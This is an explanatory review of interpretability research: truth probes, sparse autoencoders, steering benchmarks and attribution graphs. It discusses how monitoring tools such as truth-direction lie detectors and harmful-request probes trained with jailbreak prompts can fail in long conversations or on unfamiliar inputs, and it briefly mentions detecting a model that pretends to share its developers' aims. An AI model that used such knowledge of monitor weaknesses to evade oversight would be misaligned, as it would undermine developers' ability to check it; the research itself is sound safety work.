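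On new lists of four facts, these vectors made the model answer with the intended fact in 84.1 per cent of cases for a Qwen model, 53.9 per cent for Gemma and 36.2 per cent for Llama. Random directions of the same length almost never did. The vector's function is closer to "the second thing mentioned" than to "pear", the label someone might choose after seeing only the list about Alice and Bob. A truth direction could work similarly if it stood for "true according to the current speaker". Its meaning would stay constant, but the statements it marks as true and its usefulness as a lie detector would depend on who is speaking.

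Examples in a prompt can also rearrange the representations of ordinary words. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a square grid. They took a random walk between neighbouring words and gave Llama 3.1 8B the list of words visited, without mentioning the grid. To continue the list correctly, the model has to name a neighbour of the last word.

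Once the prompt contained enough of the walk, a plot of the two main components of the words' average activations showed the grid. In a similar experiment with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, presumably because both are fruits. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions in the ring.

To measure this, Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ |hᵢ − hⱼ|²

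Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and hᵢ is the average activation for word i. For three words in a row, apple–car–bird, activations at 0, 1 and 2 on a line give an energy of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, because the sum counts each pair twice. Activations at 0, 2 and 1 give 2 × (4 + 1) = 10. The energy would also be zero if every word had the same activation, so the researchers repeated the measurement with standardised activations, which rules that out. The results were noisier but similar.

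As the context grew, accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster. This turning point came later on larger grids, following a power law, so there was no single context length at which the structure appeared. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the fast rise. Copying neighbours from earlier in the prompt would give a different curve. Under the researchers' simplest copying model, accuracy on a 25-word grid after l words would be 1 − (24/25)^l, which is already 87 per cent after 50 words. As an indication of the lengths involved, *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) later used walks of up to 1,024 tokens on a grid of 36 nodes.

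The grid at least partly affects the output. When Park and colleagues changed a word's two main components to match those of another word, Llama's top prediction was a neighbour of the other word 57 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent without the change.

The result was different when the words already had a strong order. The researchers put the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order. Llama learned to follow the new order, but the calendar circle remained in the first two components and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. A probe fitted to the calendar circle would still have read the calendar correctly but missed the order the model was using for the task.

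*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) replicated the effect in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2 13B, but for some combinations of model and graph, the structure formed early and then degraded.

### Autoencoders that treat every token separately

A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text sees tokens from long passages, which might seem to solve the problem of short prompts. But its loss treats each token separately, as Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point out. For a text of T tokens, the loss is

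Σₜ |xₜ − x̂ₜ|² + λ Σₜ R(zₜ)

where x̂ₜ is the reconstruction of token t and R(zₜ) is the sparsity penalty on its latents. In Bayesian terms, the penalty expresses an assumption about which latent values are likely before anyone has seen the activations. The assumed probability is proportional to

exp(−λ Σₜ R(zₜ)) = Πₜ exp(−λ R(zₜ))

A probability that is a product over tokens assumes the tokens are independent. So if a latent for Harry Potter stays active for ten tokens, the penalty is the same as for ten unrelated latents that each fire once at that strength. The loss also assumes that the number of active latents has the same distribution at the beginning and end of a text.

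Lubana and colleagues found that activations in two language models don't fit these assumptions. The number of dimensions along which activations varied rose steadily through the text. The correlation between tokens also depended on their position. The previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance in a token's activation, though some of that would occur by chance, since 500 random directions in a 2,300-dimensional space would capture about 22 per cent of the variance.

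Under these assumptions, an autoencoder can still learn a latent that stays active for ten tokens, because such a latent may reduce reconstruction error. Lampinen and colleagues cite this work when they warn that a latent may not mean the same thing throughout a text. However, constant meaning is a separate assumption from independence, and researchers make it when they give each latent one label.

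Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into two parts. An attention layer predicts one part from earlier tokens, and a sparse autoencoder describes the rest. The sparsity constraint and the assumption of independence over time apply only to the second part. On Gemma 2 2B, the method explained 79 per cent of the variance on web text, the same as a batch top-k autoencoder.

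The predicted part followed slow changes in the text. Its similarity to the slowly varying half of the activations was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary autoencoders. In stories, it was similar for tokens in the same event and different across events. The researchers also repeated the graph task of Park and colleagues with a 500-token walk. The predicted part showed the graph clearly, while ordinary latents showed it only partially. Replacing one node's predicted part with another's changed Gemma's predictions as intended for four of the nine nodes, and no other set of latents allowed this.

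But the predicted part isn't sparse, so it doesn't provide a list of latents to label. The researchers applied automated labelling only to the remainder, which behaves much like an ordinary dictionary. In a late layer of Llama, the remainder accounted for most of the reconstruction, so the method may suit middle layers better. Future work could usefully check which part contains the flip in factuality, because an ordinary dictionary could easily represent the flip poorly if it is in the predicted part.

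### A general category in a particular word

Context also changes single words, over much shorter distances. "Walk" can be a noun or a verb, and a probe for verbs would be most useful if the difference were the same for every word. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how far it is. They averaged a model's states for each word i in each class c and split the averages into four parts:

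M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

μ is the overall average, α is what the word contributes in either class, β is what the class contributes to every word, and γ is specific to the combination. Suppose that along one direction "walk" averages 1 as a noun and 5 as a verb, and "run" averages 3 and 5. The general difference between nouns and verbs is 3, but it is 4 for "walk" and 2 for "run". γ contains these departures from the general difference.

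The researchers analysed 78 words in six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the last layer, the word itself accounted for 66 to 85 per cent of the structure in these averages. The specific combination of word and part of speech accounted for 10 to 25 per cent, more than the general noun-verb difference, which accounted for 5 to 10 per cent. After the researchers removed the general noun-verb direction, a separate probe for each word still distinguished its noun uses from its verb uses with 90 to 94 per cent accuracy in the two largest models.

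γ could simply be left over from the preceding words, since "the walk" and "to walk" differ in what comes before. As a control, the researchers trained a linear map to predict a word's state from the state just before it, using only words outside the study. This prediction accounted for 8 to 21 per cent of the combination in the last layer, across noun-verb pairs and a second test with subjects and objects. A nonlinear map made little difference.

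The control rules out a simple carry-over from the previous token, but it doesn't make γ independent of context. These models process text from left to right, so they can use only the preceding words to determine whether "walk" is a verb. The rest of γ must come from processing the word and its context together. Some of it could be a by-product of nonlinear layers. In small ReLU networks trained on an artificial language without any such combinations, the researchers still detected a tiny γ in 45 per cent of runs, compared with the 5 per cent expected from false alarms.

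A model's representation of truth might have the same structure, with one part shared by all true statements and another specific to a topic. If so, a probe trained on science questions would mostly learn the shared part, and a conversation could change how the model represents chakras without changing how it represents general facts. Nobody has yet applied this decomposition to the factuality experiments.

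### What a label from short prompts warrants

A probe fitted on short prompts is good evidence about similar prompts. In Gemma 3 27B, the probe was also reliable for general facts in long conversations, but not for claims about the subject of the conversation. Testing it only on general facts would not have revealed this problem.

Even on generic questions, the stability of a truth direction depends on how researchers find it. Lampinen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labels. They kept only the 70 of 100 runs that classified at least 90 per cent of the generic questions correctly in a short prompt. After a long conversation, many of those runs did worse than chance on generic questions.

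A probe's score can also change without a matching change in behaviour. When the researchers added a turn to the chakra conversation in which the assistant criticised its earlier answers, the direction partly recovered on questions about chakras. Its margin on questions about general facts fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8 per cent of them correctly.

A label is therefore more trustworthy if researchers have tested it on statements about the same topic, in conversations of similar length, with the model in a similar role. These tests require knowing the right answers, which is fairly easy for statements about chakras. But nobody can supply the right answer to a question such as whether the model is conscious, so researchers can't use such questions to test whether the direction has flipped.

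## Using features to detect, steer and explain

A detector for dangerous requests only has to flag them correctly, whether or not it corresponds to a distinct unit of the network's computation. But an explanation that lists the features behind an answer is accurate only if the network uses those features to produce it.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether latents help detect harmful requests. They compared an ordinary linear probe on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B with probes that used only one or a few latents.

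The researchers expected probes that use latents to do well on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can learn any pattern that separates its training examples, including accidental ones. If latents correspond to concepts the network uses, a probe limited to a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful and harmless requests from two public collections. The researchers added jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying) to some harmful prompts and reworded others to make them harmless, for example by asking only how many words they contained. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and harmless rewordings.

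Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit even the training prompts. Probes with about 20 latents did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

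Some of the information was missing from the dictionary altogether. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's full reconstruction, its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so testing only on familiar prompts would have shown almost no loss. Because the score started out nearly perfect, a drop of 0.048 means that the probe puts about one pair in 20 in the wrong order.

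Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions or have learned them badly. Accidental patterns may also have latents, in which case a probe that uses few latents is as likely to rely on one of these patterns as a probe that uses many dimensions.

Absorption could produce the same results. Suppose a dictionary has a general latent for harmful requests, but separate latents for poison, malware and forged documents have taken over those cases. A probe trained on the dictionary's latents, using examples about poison and malware, would learn to use the general latent and two of the specific ones, and would miss a request for a forged passport. A linear probe on the model's activations could still detect the request, because the direction for forged documents would include the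 general direction for harmful requests. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The comparison slightly understated the usefulness of the latents, because the researchers had already used them to improve the data. In an early version of the dataset, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so one of the latents that best separated the two groups was one that responded to question marks. The researchers removed such differences before training either kind of probe. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned them too.

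*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested latents on a much wider range of concepts. Its 113 yes-or-no tasks included whether a name belonged to a basketball player and whether a tweet was happy. The researchers made the tasks harder with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and changes in the type of text. Their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that probes on latents did not consistently beat the baselines under these conditions.

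Anthropic researchers who looked for biology-related misuse found that latents had a slight advantage when they used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues gained little from the same approach when detecting harmful intent, possibly because Gemma's activations at the end of the user's message already contained the relevant information. Their team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after these results, though they do not consider sparse autoencoders useless.

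### Finding concepts nobody listed

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that such tests use latents for the wrong task. If researchers know which concept they want to detect, they can label examples and train a probe directly on the activations. The dictionary adds no information about the concept, because its reconstruction is computed from those same activations. But researchers who don't know what to look for can't label examples of it, and a dictionary at least gives them a list of candidates.

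In one example, a dictionary trained on numerical representations of news headlines contained latents for protests, economic inequality and how-to questions, among others. Researchers can check which latents predict how much engagement a headline received and treat the descriptions of those latents as hypotheses about engagement.

Imperfect latents matter less when they are used to suggest hypotheses. A latent that fires on only half of the headlines about protests can still suggest that protests matter, and someone can then test the idea properly by labelling headlines. Dependence on the seed matters more, because a dictionary trained with another seed might have suggested other hypotheses. Someone who wants a few good ideas can tolerate this, but an auditor who wants to be sure of finding every bias in a model cannot.

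The distinction sorts the published results well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after many of those results were known, and some evidence doesn't fit. Finding an accidental pattern in a data set, such as the question marks, is a form of discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found such patterns with latents, then got similar results without them, for example by looking at the ordinary text on which a linear probe responded most strongly. Claims about discovery therefore need simple baselines as much as claims about detection do.

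### Steering towards 500 concepts

Anthropic did not report a baseline for the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration either, such as simply asking Claude to mention the bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for such comparisons and applied it to two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

The 500 concepts for each layer came from the existing descriptions of latents in Gemma Scope. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept, half with the concept and half without. The detection test included difficult negatives, in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

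For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers pushed it towards the concept. Another language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. The score is 0 if any rating is 0, for example when an answer is all about the bridge but ignores the question.

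The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection scores are AUROC values, and steering scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Average activation with the concept minus average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
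| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

In concept-by-concept comparisons, prompting beat the latent chosen by its description 94.5 per cent of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Gemma was trained to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage. But subtracting one average from another, which is about as simple as a steering method can be, also did better than the latents.

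Bad descriptions account for most of the latents' poor detection scores. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and used the training examples to find the best latent for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That is hardly better than the 0.914 they got by counting words, with no access to the network's activations.

Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. The linear probe also detected concepts very well but steered worse than the latents did. A direction that reads a feature accurately can be a poor one to write with. In the earlier example of two overlapping features, A along (1, 0) and B along (0.8, 0.6), the vector (1, −1.333) reads A perfectly. But

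(1, −1.333) = 2.78 × (1, 0) − 2.22 × (0.8, 0.6)

so adding it to the activations would add 2.78 units of A and remove 2.22 units of B. The output would change in two ways, only one of which the researcher intended. This may be part of the reason why probes steer badly, though AxBench did not test it.

Stronger steering also made every method worse at following instructions. The best strength therefore differs between concepts. Wu and colleagues chose it separately for each concept, using five instructions to select the strength and five others to measure the result.

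### A partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) that AxBench had underestimated sparse autoencoders. They replaced the machine-written descriptions with tags that people had given to their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. They counted a post as a match for a latent if the share of the post's tokens on which the latent fired exceeded a threshold. They then looked for the tags that best fitted each latent's matches.

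Their measure of fit was an adjusted F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c × FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts with the tag that the latent matched, FP the number without the tag that it matched, and FN the number with the tag that it missed. The weight c depends on how common the tag is, which makes scores for rare and common tags comparable. With the settings used, a false match counts about ten times as much as a miss for a tag on 1 per cent of posts. This favours high thresholds, so a post tends to count as a match only if the latent fires often in it. The reason for this choice is that people often leave out tags for topics they mention only briefly, so many posts that mention Europe will not have the tag.

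Jørgensen and Hansen discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, as well as latents with little estimated effect on the output. They kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs and steered Gemma 2 9B with those latents.

The results were sometimes odd. With a latent for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. This response scored 1.5. With a latent for China, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing. This one scored 0 because it ignored the instruction.

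On several forums, the overall scores were about as high as AxBench's figure for LoRA but below those for prompting. On the rating for including the concept, latents scored almost as high as prompting. The tags therefore describe these latents' effect on the output fairly well, even though the researchers matched tags to latents using only what the latents respond to. Removing the filter for effect on the output made only a modest difference.

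The LoRA and latent results are not directly comparable, because LoRA was tested on AxBench's own concepts, whereas the latents steered towards Stack Exchange tags, which tend to be simpler. Prompting also improved with the new labels, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that simpler labels may explain part of the gain, but point out that latents narrowed the gap to prompting when both used the same labels.

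The 2026 study also set a different task from AxBench, where a method is given a concept and has to produce it. The study kept only the 50 best-fitting pairs from dictionaries with about 131,000 latents each. With 100 randomly chosen latents and their existing descriptions, the results were close to AxBench's low scores. The latents that the study's method selected steered better than random ones even with the existing descriptions, so part of the improvement came from choosing better latents.

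Jørgensen and Hansen chose a steering strength for each latent, and they say that AxBench used one strength for all latents. But according to Wu and colleagues, AxBench also chose the strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more instructions to make the choice, 20 for each pair.

The judge also made some mistakes. When steered with a latent for Spain, the model wrote a comment in Spanish in a piece of code, and the judge scored it 0 on whether it included the concept. Such errors could affect any of the methods, and a small trial with students found no clear sign that the judge favoured one over another.

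Together, the two studies suggest that some latents steer well and most don't, at least under their current descriptions. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to confirm what a particular latent does, but it doesn't help much if the concept someone needs is not among those that steer well. The method may also depend on the model, because Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the public dictionaries for it.

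### Attribution graphs

Explaining an answer requires showing which features led to which others, not just finding a direction that works for detection or steering. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs for this purpose. The method starts by building a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLPs. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Circuit Tracing* applied the method to simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model.

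The replacement is never exact, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes, which hold the part of the MLP outputs that the latents don't reproduce. If an MLP adds 3.0 to the score for a word and the latents account for 2.4, the error node contributes the other 0.6. These nodes make the replacement's output match the original model's on that prompt, but nobody knows what the 0.6 represents.

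The documentation of the open-source version, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, describes the next step. The program calculates the direct effect of every active latent, error node and input token on every other latent and on the scores for possible next words. The researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt so that these effects add up. The graph therefore doesn't show why attention moved information from one token to another.

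A full graph is too large to read, so researchers remove the weaker parts and group the rest by hand. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to a review of the paper, they combined related latents into "supernodes", such as one for Texas. They then tested the graph in the original model by suppressing, activating or swapping these groups and checking whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

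Such a graph shows only the latents that are active on one prompt, so the average quality of the dictionary can be misleading. Suppose 900 of 1,000 latents are interpretable and each fires on one token in 10,000, while the other 100 are uninterpretable and each fires on one token in ten. An average token then activates ten uninterpretable latents and about 0.1 interpretable ones. Although 90 per cent of the dictionary is interpretable, about 99 per cent of what the reader sees is not. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend weighting interpretability scores by how often each latent fires.

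Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them what they judged to be satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is hard to quantify. Their published case studies come from these successes, so an arbitrary prompt may not yield an equally clear account. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) likewise claims only that the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps behind an output.

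### From Dallas to Austin

In one of those successes, Haiku answers "Austin" to a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or it could have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital.

The graph contains two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". In the stronger one, the token "Dallas" activates a group of latents for Texas, which combine with latents for naming a capital to raise the score for "Austin". The weaker route doesn't pass through Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with latents for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it uses Texas as an intermediate step.

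Splitting would probably change this account little. Suppose that a Texas latent with an effect of 1.2 on the answer becomes three latents, for Texan cities, Texan politics and everything else, with effects of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. A researcher who groups them still gets a total of 1.2. But removing weak parts of the graph before grouping could distort the result. With a cut-off of 0.45, only the third latent would survive, and Texas would seem less than half as important as it is.

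Absorption could change the conclusion. If a latent for Dallas had absorbed the Texas direction, the general Texas latents might not fire on this prompt. The graph would run straight from Dallas to Austin, and a researcher would conclude that Haiku had memorised the answer, although the network still used its representation of Texas. Suppressing the Dallas latent would also change the answer, which would seem to confirm the mistake. To find the error, the researcher would have to train a probe for Texas on other cities and remove only that direction from the Dallas latent, as Chanin and colleagues did with the letter S.

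The effect of another seed is harder to predict. Nelson and colleagues found that dictionaries from different runs often activate different latents on the same input. Two graphs of the same prompt could therefore look quite different in detail. The account would still hold if both dictionaries had a group of latents for Texas and swapping either group had the same effect. This seems likely for a concept as common as Texas, since frequent latents tend to reappear, but less likely for a rare one.

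Most comparisons between seeds have been of latents rather than circuits. To test circuits directly, researchers could train two transcoders on the same model with different seeds and give each one's graphs to a separate group. Each group would write down its explanation and predict the effects of a fixed list of changes to the original model's activations, and agreement on these predictions would matter more than agreement on the latents.

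Neurons offer a partial check because they don't depend on a dictionary's random seed. The neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues traced in Llama also went from the city to its state before reaching the capital. Llama is a different model, so this doesn't confirm the Haiku graph, but it makes the intermediate step less likely to be an artifact of transcoders.

### True units or useful ones

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation like this needs the network's true units. On one view, a network computes with a definite set of features, and an explanation is correct only if it uses them. Smith and colleagues describe this as the hope that latents capture a canonical set of concepts inside the model. They think current sparse autoencoders are far from capturing such a set, and they are not sure one exists.

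The alternative is to accept any decomposition that is useful. Smith and colleagues argue that a decent approximation may be enough to debug a strange failure or to find out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. They therefore chose a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability, the harmful-intent test, and found that latents did not improve on existing methods.

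A natural test of an explanation is whether it predicts the effects of interventions. The Texas group passes this test for the swap with California, whether or not "Texas" is a basic unit of the network. Two different decompositions could also pass equally well, just as two sets of axes can describe the same plane. Anyone who holds that the network has true units would then have to say what further fact makes one decomposition correct.

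The difficulty is deciding which interventions count. A decomposition can predict the effect of swapping Texas for California on 20 prompts and fail on the next, as the truth direction failed when a conversation moved to chakras. Each new kind of prompt or intervention rules out some of the decompositions that passed earlier tests. If only one decomposition passed every possible test, it would be hard to distinguish from the true one. In practice researchers stop testing long before that, so the choice between the two positions depends on how far they need a decomposition to generalise.

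How much missing cases and unstable latents matter also depends on the kind of claim. Researchers can test whether the Texas latents contribute to "Austin" by changing those latents, without a complete list of features. But a claim that nothing in the network represents an intention to deceive the user covers everything the latents leave out, including the error nodes. Researchers who hoped to make a model safe by going through all of its features have the most reason to be disappointed by missing cases and by latents that change with the seed, because they needed a complete list.

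Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from 2026, explain activations in words rather than with a fixed dictionary of features, so there are no latents to split or to match between seeds. But two training runs could still produce different descriptions of the same activation, and a fluent description could be wrong. Researchers would again have to change the activations and check whether the output changes as the description implies.
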